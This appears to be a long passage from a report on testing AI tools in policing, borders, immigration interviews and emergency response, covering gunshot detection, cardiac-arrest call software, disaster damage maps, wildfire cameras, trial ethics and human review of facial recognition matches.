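Cook and Soliman found that ShotSpotter detected 60% of confirmed shootings in the Durham pilot area. This probably overstates its detection rate, because the total includes shootings that police learned of only from ShotSpotter but leaves out those that neither ShotSpotter nor anyone else reported. 911 calls provide a fairer check because they are independent of ShotSpotter. The system sent an alert for about 46% of the confirmed shootings that residents reported by calling 911.

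Shootings with a wounded or dead victim are an even better reference, because they are hard to overlook. Of the 52 in the Durham pilot area, ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 and residents called 911 about 50. Some of the misses involved indoor gunfire or silenced weapons, which ShotSpotter doesn't claim to detect. But system failure or human error caused eight of the misses, and 14 people were shot in those incidents. In Chicago, police reported missed or wrongly located shootings to the company at least 575 times in 2023, according to Type Investigations (2024).

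The system finds some shootings that residents don't report. In New York, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings had no 911 call. Officers spent 427 hours that month on alerts they couldn't confirm, or about 13 hours for each of those 33 shootings. The system probably added fewer hours than that, because police would have gone to some of the unconfirmed incidents anyway after a 911 call.

#### Live-fire tests

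Testers of a gunshot detection system can create their own ground truth by firing guns. In December 2018, Pittsburgh police ran 162 tests at nine places around the city, firing 324 shots from three handguns into a bullet trap. ShotSpotter detected gunfire in every test and located 96.9% of the incidents to within 25 metres, according to Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021), in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment*.

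These are good results for location, but the detection rate is less informative. All the authors worked for ShotSpotter. The wind was light, and Pittsburgh's sensors were unusually dense. By the rule of three, 162 independent tests without a miss would put the true miss rate below about 2%, but these tests weren't independent, because shots from the same spot echo off the same buildings. The police fired only guns, so the test couldn't measure false alerts.

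A better test would mix gunshots with firecrackers, nail guns and backfiring engines, at times the company's reviewers don't know in advance. It would cover windy nights and areas with fewer sensors. In normal use, the police could also choose 100 unconfirmed alerts at random and investigate them with a daylight search, a check of nearby cameras and visits to neighbours. They should do the same for a sample of loud noises the company dismissed. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that evidence such as casings or video is missing for the vast majority of incidents and that some of the classifier's training examples probably have the wrong label. A test against the company's own labels would therefore repeat its reviewers' mistakes.

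Chicago may soon run a trial of this kind. Mayor Brandon Johnson switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024. In November 2026, more than 72% of voters backed a non-binding referendum to restart gunshot detection, and the city council voted 43–7 to press for a new contract, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. Johnson wants a free pilot to test accuracy before any new contract. His caution is reasonable, since the city used the old system for years without settling how accurate it was. CBS News reported in June 2026 that the city doesn't own the data SoundThinking collected there. A new contract should therefore give the city the alerts, the dismissed sounds and the audio.

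Much of the recent argument in Chicago is about police response times. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that they fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that had lost their sensors. But responses to emergencies that didn't involve gunfire also got faster, so removing the sensors may not be the cause. SoundThinking objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis doesn't measure whether the system detects gunfire that nobody reports. The company is right, and a properly designed pilot could measure this.

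### iBorderCtrl and the problem of validity

More data would help settle how well ShotSpotter works, because a gunshot makes a distinctive noise. Other tools are designed to detect a signal that may not exist. For example, the European Union spent about €4.5 million from 2016 to 2019 on iBorderCtrl, a research project that included an automated lie detector for travellers. An animated border guard asked questions while software analysed tiny facial movements recorded by a webcam and produced a deception score.

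In an early experiment, the developers asked about 30 volunteers to tell the truth or lie about the contents of a suitcase. The software was right roughly three-quarters of the time. With so few volunteers, its true accuracy could easily be below 60% or close to 90%. Even if the software were right about 75% of liars and 75% of honest people, a border with 100 liars among 10,000 travellers would get 75 correct alerts and 2,475 false ones.

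The main problem is validity, or whether a tool measures what its users think it measures, and a larger experiment would not solve it. The volunteers lied because a researcher told them to, and they had nothing to lose. A real smuggler may have rehearsed, and an honest asylum seeker may be terrified. Software that scored 99% on staged interviews might have learned to recognize acting. Psychologists have not found a facial movement that reliably indicates a lie. In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 supposed cues to deception and found that many had little or no connection with it.

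An agency should therefore ask for evidence of validity before any accuracy figure. The supplier should explain why lying would produce the signal, and independent researchers should have found that signal in people with something real at stake. The tool also has to distinguish liars from people who are merely frightened, tired or speaking a second language. If the supplier can't show all this, the agency should reject the tool without a field trial. A trial would be hard to interpret anyway, because border guards would learn the truth mainly about the travellers they chose to investigate.

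The EU's AI Act lists lie detectors at borders as high-risk rather than banning them, so a future supplier could still get one approved based on documentation and tests. Regulators who review those tests will need to consider validity as well as accuracy.

### Translation in immigration interviews

Translation has a sounder basis, and people who speak both languages can judge the output, but they are seldom present when it is used. In June 2025, ICE began using a real-time translation tool, developed with Microsoft Azure, that it classes as high-impact. The agency has disclosed the tool's risks and its precautions, according to FedScoop, but doesn't seem to have published any accuracy results.

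A proper test would start with recordings of real interviews, or with scripts based on them, including background noise, interruptions and regional accents. The testers should run the whole system on this audio, because a speech recognition error will spoil the translation even if the translation software is excellent. They should test translation in both directions, since an applicant who hears the wrong question may give a damaging answer.

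Two bilingual assessors then compare each statement with its translation, without seeing each other's marks. If possible, they also mark translations by human interpreters, without knowing which are human, because interpreters make mistakes too. A third assessor settles disagreements. The agency should report how often the first two disagreed, since some statements have more than one acceptable translation. Translating the output back into the original language is a poor substitute, because the second translation can hide an error in the first.

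Counting errors equally would be misleading. "I was arrested" differs from "I was not arrested" by one word, but it could decide the case. Assessors can give more points to errors with worse consequences (the points here are only illustrative):

| Error | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | The sentence is clumsy but the meaning survives | 1 |
| Wrong detail | The date of entry is a year out | 5 |
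| Change to a fact that could decide the case | "They threatened me" becomes "I threatened them" | 25 |

Suppose one tool makes 40 awkward translations in 1,000 statements, at one point each, for a total of 40 points. Another makes only ten but changes four decisive facts, at 25 points each, for a total of 110. The second tool is much more dangerous even though it makes far fewer errors. The agency also needs a separate limit on the worst errors, so that good grammar elsewhere can't offset them.

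The agency should measure the error rate separately for each language. Suppose 95% of interviews are in Spanish, with serious errors in 0.5% of statements, and 5% are in Mam, a Mayan language of Guatemala, with serious errors in 20%. The overall rate is only about 1.5%. By the rule of three, the agency needs about 300 statements in Mam without a serious error to show that the rate is below 1%, and more if many come from the same speaker. Assessors for such languages are hard to find. If the agency can't find enough for a language, it hasn't tested the tool in that language and should use a human interpreter. It should also check that officers choose the right language, because a Mam speaker may know enough Spanish to answer simple questions but not to explain a fear of returning home.

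Once the tool is in use, the agency should record interviews and have assessors review a random sample each month, because complaints will reveal few of the errors. Random sampling also works for the language models that ICE uses to sort tips from the public. Staff who read only the top of the list won't see the tips the model ranked lowest, so someone should regularly read a random sample of those.

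## Testing AI in emergency response

Testers have to measure an emergency system's speed as well as its accuracy, because a correct answer is of little use if it comes too late. They also need to compare the system with the realistic alternative, which may be a dispatcher with several callers on hold or a damage survey that takes weeks. A tool that makes mistakes can still improve on that. A missed case, such as an untreated cardiac arrest, usually does more harm than a false alarm that sends an ambulance for nothing, though this is less true when every ambulance is already out. Disasters are especially hard to test for, because each one differs from those in the training data.

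### Recognising cardiac arrest by telephone

An emergency dispatcher can talk a caller through chest compressions until help arrives, but only after recognising that the patient's heart has stopped. Dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. Copenhagen's ambulance service therefore tried using software to analyse emergency calls as they happen. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* explains that one model turns the audio into text and another classifies the text. The software updates the estimated probability of a cardiac arrest every second and can alert the dispatcher when it passes a threshold.

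Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the software on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. They used a national registry to identify which patients had had a cardiac arrest. The software recognised 85% of arrests, about the same as in an earlier test on recorded calls. It recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also gave more false alerts.

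| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The team also ran a randomised trial of whether the alerts helped dispatchers. Each time the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, it was randomly assigned either to alert the dispatcher or only to record the detection. The analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. They took about 1.7 minutes either way, although the alerts came about 20 seconds earlier on average. They were also about equally likely to start instructions for chest compressions with or without alerts.

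The trial is good evidence that an accurate model doesn't automatically improve a service, but it doesn't prove that alerts are useless. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of two percentage points in recognition to a gain of seven. The trial was also unlikely to detect a benefit, because it covered only calls on which the software raised an alert, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests in those calls unaided. Alerts could have added at most 9.5 points, but the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a gain of ten.

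If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That would increase emergency dispatches by only 2.7%, which a city might well accept unless it often runs out of ambulances.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

A later Swedish trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), had a more encouraging result. It covered 1,245 occasions when at least two low-priority patients were waiting for an ambulance. Each time, the dispatcher selected the patients on screen. In half the cases, chosen at random, the software marked the patient it rated most at risk. In the rest, it stored its ratings without showing them.

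The researchers judged each decision by the patients' vital signs when the ambulance crew arrived. This was sensible because they had trained the software to predict other things, such as hospital admission, and the crews didn't know which patients it had marked. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with the software's advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved this 55.7% of the time, partly because ties counted as correct.

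The gain is modest, and the evidence for it is fragile. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. They acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could change whether the result is statistically significant. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the process when the software gave them no advice, which suggests that they liked the software but weakens the comparison.

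Swedish dispatchers picked the software's top-rated patient 81% of the time when they could see the rating, compared with 54% when they couldn't. The advice changed their decisions, unlike the alerts in Copenhagen, possibly because the Swedish dispatchers asked for it when they had to choose, while the Danish alerts interrupted a call and were usually wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies from 2021 to August 2026, and these two are the only randomised trials among them. Eleven of the others developed a model on past data, and none of those tested it on independent data from elsewhere or checked its calibration. One of the eleven shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide. Its model classified 60.8% of patients correctly, against 47.6% for call-centre specialists, but it more often made the more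 dangerous mistake of rating patients as less urgent than they were (8.1% of patients, against 6.7% for the specialists).

### Software that answers the phone

American call centres have begun to let software talk to callers. Carey's *Survey* (2026), a poll of 740 emergency communications staff, found that 42% of centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI of some kind. In March 2026, San Diego County's sheriff put an AI system on the non-emergency line. Dispatchers still answer every 911 call. The system tries to work out what callers need and sends them to the right office. If it can't, they join a queue for a dispatcher.

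*Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that, after a week, the department's AI system had kept almost 20% of non-emergency calls away from dispatchers. Callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds one Tuesday, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. These results are promising, but a comparison of two Tuesdays is weak evidence, and neither the share of calls diverted nor the wait times show how many emergencies the system misrouted.

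People sometimes ring a non-emergency line in an emergency, or fail to realise that they have one. San Diego County's line receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day, according to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*. If the system diverted 300 of them a day and one diverted call in 1,000 were an emergency, it would divert about two emergencies a week. To show that the rate is lower, staff would have to listen to about 3,000 diverted calls without finding an emergency, by the rule of three. The system would divert that many calls in ten days, so the check is practical.

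Police in Sparks, Nevada, spent four months testing their AI assistant's rules for transferring calls, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*. This is a good precaution, especially if the test calls include people who whisper, speak little English or describe a stroke as "feeling a bit odd". Testers should also measure the time until a human answers, because a correct transfer could still be dangerous if the caller then waits two minutes in a queue.

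### Grading damage from the air

After a hurricane or earthquake, rescue teams want to know which streets are worst hit. Software can grade the damage to each building by comparing pictures from before and after the disaster, or by examining only the later ones. A common scale has four grades: no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. But *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that researchers define the task inconsistently, so a buyer should check whether a score refers to all four grades or only to "damaged" and "intact".

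Two figures matter most: recall, the share of damaged buildings that the software finds, and precision, another name for positive predictive value, here the share of its damage flags that are right. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A "macro" F1 averages the scores for each grade, so that a rare grade counts as much as a common one.

#### A new disaster

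AI systems often score much lower on unfamiliar disasters. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which software had to outline every building and grade its damage. The team that did best on new images from familiar disasters scored 0.513 out of 1 on them, but 0.069 on a Californian wildfire and a Jamaican hurricane that were absent from the training data. Every team's score fell, and the highest on the new disasters was 0.182. The fall is alarming, although 0.182 doesn't mean that 18% of buildings were right, because the measure is strict about outlines as well as grades.

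Software that maps building damage can perform differently from one disaster to the next, partly because damage looks different. The share of damaged buildings also changes, as *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) describes. Suppose software finds 80% of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 10% of intact ones. If half of a city's buildings are damaged, 89% of the software's flags are right, compared with only 30% if 5% of the buildings are damaged.

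Software can also learn shortcuts, such as estimating damage from the number of buildings in an image. *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) warns that tests can't reveal this when training and test images are drawn at random from the same disasters. Testers should hold out whole disasters from training and use them for the test. They should also measure how well a model scores without the images, because a good score would mean that it can pass the test without using visible signs of damage.

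#### Checks on the ground

Microsoft's HASTE platform avoids some of these problems by training a small model for each disaster on examples that an analyst labels in the new pictures. According to *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), this approach achieved 86% precision and 80% recall against checks on the ground after a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023, and took under two hours per scene.

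Most of HASTE's other results come from people checking the same kind of imagery, and they can't see damage under an intact roof either. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, such checks put recall at 96% in Black River. But cloud hid 65,000 of the area's 110,000 buildings. If damage was equally common under the cloud, the map showed only about 39% of the damaged buildings. HASTE marks buildings under cloud as unknown, and emergency managers need to keep that label when they pass the map on.

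An outside study of the 2023 earthquake in Turkey suggests that the measured accuracy of a damage map depends heavily on how the damage is checked. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) compared damage maps from Microsoft and Google with the condition of 38 hospitals and dialysis centres. Each map found three of the seven damaged facilities. Microsoft's map found all three damaged hospitals and Google's found two, but the researchers had judged hospital damage from satellite pictures. For dialysis centres, where they had reports from the ground, Microsoft's map found none of the four that were damaged and Google's found one. The numbers are tiny, and the difference may partly reflect the larger size of hospitals. Still, clinics can't safely rely on a map to show that they are intact if it misses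 most of the damage confirmed on the ground.

Averaging the damage over small areas raised the recall of Microsoft's maps to 71%, but also produced more false alarms. These maps are therefore better for choosing which neighbourhood to visit first than for deciding whether one household gets aid. An agency that wants to use them for aid decisions should send engineers to check a random sample of buildings, including those marked as intact or unknown.

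Drones take sharper pictures but bring practical difficulties. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes a model that graded damage to 415 buildings in 18 minutes after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. It had a macro F1 of 0.554 on unfamiliar disasters, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. In the field, building outlines didn't line up with the pictures, which cut performance by at least 39% until staff corrected them. Poor wireless connections also delayed the results. The researchers inspected every output by hand and have not yet measured whether the maps led to faster or better decisions.

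### Spotting fires and people in the water

California watches for wildfires with more than 1,200 cameras. Software scans the images for smoke, and people check the alerts. An official at Cal Fire, the state fire agency, told KBIA (*AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West*, 2026) that in 2025 cameras detected 915 fires before the public reported them. In a camera maker's announcement published by SecurityInfoWatch (*AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California*), the same official says that the system gave alerts for 3,600 fires, more than half of them before a 911 call, which would be over 1,800 fires. The two statements may count different things, and neither figure can be used to measure performance until the agency publishes its definitions.

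Lead time is the interval between the camera's alert and the first report from a person. An Arizona utility puts its average at about 45 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026). A few very early alerts can raise the average well above the typical lead time. If alerts came 200 minutes before the first report at two remote fires, ten minutes before at five others and at the same time as the report at three more, the average would be 45 minutes but the median would be ten. A fair report would give the median and include fires that people reported first or that the cameras never saw.

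Cameras could miss many wildfires. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026), which argues for drones instead, estimates that California's cameras could have detected at most 49.8% of 817 fires in 2024 if they can see 10 kilometres, or 92.8% if they can see 32. Both figures assume that the software never misses a fire within range. A distant fire has to grow before a camera can detect it, so testers should report results by distance and fire size.

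Tests of fire detectors should report results for faint smoke and visible flames separately. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) tested two detectors set to find 95% of fire and smoke images overall. The detectors found over 99% of images with both flames and smoke, but only about 91–92% of those with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire.

AI that looks for smoke in camera pictures can raise false alarms over fog, cloud, dust and, on one Colorado mountain, a snow blower. Even a low false alarm rate per picture can be unmanageable across a network. If 1,240 cameras each send one picture a minute, a 1% rate means nearly 18,000 false alarms a day, though software can merge repeated alerts about the same cloud. General-purpose AI models don't solve the problem yet. In *AI4Fire* (2026), six of them found only 51–64% of smoke pictures unaided.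 Giving them an earlier picture of the same view raised this to 55–74%, but four of the models also produced more false alarms.

The US Coast Guard used an AI tool to spot people in the water, but had retired it by July 2026. FedScoop reports that the DHS inventory had listed this high-impact tool as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2024. Such a tool is fairly easy to test. Crews can put dummies or trained volunteers in the water at known positions, in calm and rough seas, by day and by night, and compare what the tool detects with what a human lookout spots without being told the positions.

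### A test plan

An agency can begin with tests that can't harm anyone and move on only if the system stays within its limits.

| Step | What the agency does | What it learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs recorded calls or past disasters through the system at normal speed | Hits, misses and the time to each alert | Whether the live connection works |
| Silent running | Runs the system on live cases but hides its output from staff | Accuracy and downtime on current cases | How staff will respond |
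| Exercise | Gives staff the output during a simulated emergency | Whether they can use it under pressure | How often rare errors occur |
| Failure test | Cuts the power, network or software during an exercise | How quickly staff notice and switch to the manual method | How they would cope for several days |
| Limited live use | Shows the output at a few sites or for less urgent cases | Its effect on real decisions | Its effect on the most urgent cases |

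Replaying past emergency calls to test a system requires the original recordings, with shouting and background noise, rather than clean transcripts. The calls should be more recent than the system's training data. The system must also receive each call as it unfolds, or it may use words from the fifth minute to recognise a cardiac arrest in the first.

A silent trial, in which the AI runs but staff don't see its output, has to last long enough to include the rare cases that matter. With about 300 cardiac arrests, an agency could measure a detection rate of 85% to within four percentage points. Copenhagen would have that many in three or four months, but a centre with a tenth of the calls would need about three years and should share a test with others. The agency also has to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output reveals an emergency that staff have missed. With wildfire cameras,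 a separate analyst can record the time of each alert and then pass on any real fire, so that the trial doesn't leave a known fire unreported.

#### When the system fails

The Copenhagen trial shows why it matters to test what happens when a system fails. Because of downtime, the software processed only 75% of calls, so it would have caught about 64% of all cardiac arrests in the period, fewer than dispatchers did. Dispatchers also couldn't tell whether the software was running unless an alert appeared. That suited the trial, but in ordinary use a dispatcher might think the software had found no sign of cardiac arrest when it had actually crashed. The screen should show clearly when the system is down.

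A failure test should include partial failures too, such as a frozen camera picture, a delayed audio feed or a connection too slow to send drone images. The agency measures how long staff take to notice, how long they take to switch over and how many cases they lose in between.

The manual fallback plan has to specify who decides to switch, which staff take over and what they work from, such as printed question cards, paper maps or radio. It also needs enough staff. If San Diego's system failed, its calls would return to the dispatchers, and 17 of their 115 posts were vacant in March 2026. The county should rehearse the switch at a busy hour, and repeat the exercise as staff get used to the software.

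### When a randomised trial is ethical

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether a tool improves a service, but it means withholding the tool from some people who might benefit. This is acceptable when experts don't know whether the tool helps, everyone still gets the normal service, and an independent group can stop the trial if patients come to harm. The Copenhagen trial met at least the first two conditions. The software was better than dispatchers at detecting cardiac arrests, but nobody knew whether its alerts would help dispatchers or distract them.

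Patients in an emergency can't usually consent in advance. In Sweden, an ethics board allowed the researchers to inform patients by post afterwards and let them withdraw their data. The researchers dropped 17% of the otherwise usable cases for this reason, a considerable loss but one justified by respect for patients' wishes. They also limited the risk by including only low-priority patients and setting up a committee to watch for safety problems. In Denmark, the ethics committee waived approval and advance registration, and the team registered the trial only in August 2019, almost a year after it began. Other agencies shouldn't copy this, because advance registration stops researchers from choosing the most flattering outcome later.

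It would be wrong in a trial to withhold an ambulance, hide a confirmed wildfire from firefighters or send 911 callers to a machine with no way to reach a person. A trial too small to answer its question is also hard to justify, because it exposes people to risk for little benefit.

Agencies can often randomise the order of a rollout. If a state can afford cameras at only 40 of 100 equally suitable sites this year, it can draw lots and compare how large fires grow near sites with and without cameras. Call centres can start using a new tool in random order, a few each month. After a hurricane, analysts shouldn't hold back a finished damage map. But if they can map only one of two equally damaged towns first, they can toss a coin to choose and later compare how soon help reached each.

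## Testing officers and the system together

Agencies usually answer worries about false alerts by pointing out that a person checks each one. In Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a minister describes a facial recognition match as "only ever one piece of intelligence" in a wider investigation. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the software in a British retrospective search lists the most similar images, an operator verifies any match, and an investigator receives the result.

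These checks make wrong matches harmless only if the operator rejects nearly all of them or the investigator discovers the mistake before arresting anyone. An agency can test how often each happens. Experiments and inspections so far suggest that people stop some wrong matches but let many through.

### Why lookalikes are hard to check

A face match is harder to verify than a baggage alarm, which a screener can check by opening the bag. The officer has only two similar pictures to compare, and a larger database contains closer lookalikes.

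Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested how this affects witnesses. Participants studied photographs of a "culprit" and later tried to pick him out of six pictures. In some line-ups, the researchers replaced the culprit with the closest match that software could find among 500, 5,000 or 24,000 police photographs of other men. The larger the database, the more often participants picked this innocent man and the more confident they were in their mistake.

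The other five faces ranked only 21st to 25th in similarity, so police might reduce the effect by choosing more similar faces. All the photographs were of Black men, and participants studied a photograph rather than witnessing a robbery. But police search databases of tens of millions of images, so real searches should return even closer lookalikes than the experiment did.

Reviewers have the same difficulty as witnesses. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, showed each of 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm would have wrongly matched, and three showed the same person. The volunteers had no time limit and didn't know what the algorithm had decided. They caught some of the errors, but fewer at stricter security settings, where the algorithm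 wrongly matches only the closest lookalikes. They also caught more errors from some algorithms than from others, but each algorithm had only nine wrong pairs, so a few unusual faces could explain the difference.

An agency therefore can't measure its officers at one threshold and assume they will do as well at another. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts wrong matches from 100 to 10, and officers catch 70% of wrong matches at the old threshold but only 50% at the new one. The errors that get past them fall from 30 to 5. The stricter threshold is still much better, but an agency that assumed officers would still catch 70% would have predicted 3 errors.

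Long candidate lists add to the difficulty. A Michigan State Police examiner chose the ninth image from a list of 243 in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which Australian government face examiners worked through lists of 10, 50 or 100 images. The examiners made more false identifications and found fewer of the right people when the lists were longer.

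Most searches also fail to find anyone. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive results from 4,006 Police Scotland searches (2%). Suppose a force makes 4,000 searches and the culprit is on the list in 80 of them. If reviewers find all 80 but wrongly pick somebody from 2% of the other lists, investigators receive 80 correct leads and 78 wrong ones.

### How well people match faces

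Most people easily recognise a friend in a bad photograph, but matching strangers' faces is much harder. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) report in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* that people make errors in up to 20% of comparisons, even with good, evenly lit pictures. People get worse at spotting mismatches during a long session or under time pressure.

Experience doesn't seem to make officers much better at matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They were no more accurate than students, and their length of service and training made no difference.

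Checking several candidates returned by a search is harder still. In White, Dunn and colleagues' *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), participants checked lists of candidates from software that screens passport applications for fraud. They were wrong more than half the time with adults and more than 60% of the time with children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. For comparison, *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes a similar test in which the right person is among eight faces in half of the trials, so someone who always answered "not here" would be right 50% of the time.

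Argueta and colleagues cite a study in which professional facial examiners did better, getting about 70% correct when checking eight candidates. These examiners learn to compare individual features methodically, which takes time that an officer beside a camera van doesn't have. The study also used older software, so the lookalikes it returned were probably less convincing than today's.

White, Kemp and colleagues found very large differences between officers, some of whom were highly accurate. An agency could therefore gain a lot by using a face-matching test, instead of rank or experience, to choose its reviewers. About a decade ago, London's Metropolitan Police set up a unit of "super-recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026).

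### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's answer, even when there are signs that it is wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which participants saw each pair of faces with a label from a fictitious algorithm. The label was right in 60% of trials, wrong in 20% and "unresolved" in the rest. Participants did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even when the researchers had told them to ignore it. The paper also reports that people rely on the software more when they have to hurry.

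In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 376 volunteers pairs of faces with an earlier decision attached. The decision shifted the volunteers' judgment by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a person or a computer. A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's decision may therefore be biased even if the software's score is hidden. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that people rely more on the algorithm when the faces are masked, although masks also leave the algorithm less of the face to analyze.

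However, hiding the software's answer can deprive officers of useful help. Modern algorithms are often much better than the average person at comparing faces, and *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that their advice helps people catch rare mismatches, although it can also mislead them. A sensible compromise is for officers to record their own judgment before seeing the score. This only partly solves the problem in a face search, because the officer already knows that the software has flagged the pair.

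Trained staff may be less prone to automation bias than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Several of the nine used online workers, who get paid for speed and have no stake in the answer.

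The best-known field evidence comes from the Metropolitan Police's early live trials, in which eight of 42 alerts proved correct. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published a study of the trials in 2019 that also recorded how officers responded to the alerts. Officers dismissed 16 and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

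If all 16 dismissed alerts were wrong, the officers rejected 16 of the 30 alerts known to be wrong, or just over half. The software now makes far fewer false alerts, so officers stop fewer people by mistake. But this doesn't show that officers have become better at rejecting the remaining false alerts, which are probably harder to spot.

### What the inspectors found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects the police in England and Wales, reported on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. Its inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency that spring. British law enforcement bodies make more than 300,000 search requests a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

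HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators, who are more likely to request facial recognition searches, didn't understand that they must corroborate a match through further enquiries. Some acted on leads without corroborating them. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectorate as finding that relying too heavily on the technology "led to inappropriate investigative action" in a small number of cases.

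That is only partly reassuring, because forces often lacked the records to show how well they used the technology. They are supposed to audit at least 1% of their searches, but only 12 of the 43 forces showed that they had. Two of those audited the required number and ten audited more. Of the rest, seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the national database, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none at all.

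The inspectorate also reviewed how police had responded to racial and other bias in the national database's software. Police raised the match threshold in November 2024, which reduced both false positives and successful matches, but lowered it later that month after operational staff complained. This left officers to catch more of the errors. The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

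On the same day, the Home Office published a separate survey of 779 users of the national database, 13% of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Respondents may not be typical, and some may have forgotten a course. But they are licensed users, so the detectives who receive their leads may well know even less about facial recognition.

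Biometric Update also reports that about a third of officers wrongly thought a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure whether it does. The article doesn't attribute this figure to the survey or the inspection, so it may describe only the 779 users and not police officers generally.

The inspector general for New York's police department reported similar gaps that November. The department's policy requires a second examiner and a supervisor to review each possible match before investigators receive it. According to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*, the main Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025. About 33% of the searches that the separate Intelligence Division recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as having no supervisory review.

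The inspector general acknowledged that the written rules on supervision were ambiguous. Police units had also failed to document reviews by second examiners, so nobody can tell how many took place. The investigation followed a complaint, the Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), which alleged that an Intelligence Division unit runs searches when the main section finds no match. If so, those searches need extra supervision, because the culprit is less likely to be in the database and any face the software returns is more likely to be someone else's.

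Some former New York examiners had also edited pictures extensively before searching. Reviewers should always compare a candidate with the original picture, since editing can create a likeness that wasn't there.

### How a match becomes an arrest

In Detroit in 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Argueta and colleagues describe how the mistake passed from one step to the next:

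1. Police searched for a face from surveillance video, and the software returned an old booking photograph of Woodruff.
2. Police prepared a line-up of six pictures. They used neither the booking photograph nor her recent driving licence picture, but an older licence picture.
3. The victim picked Woodruff.
4. Police arrested her. She had been eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy.
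5. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

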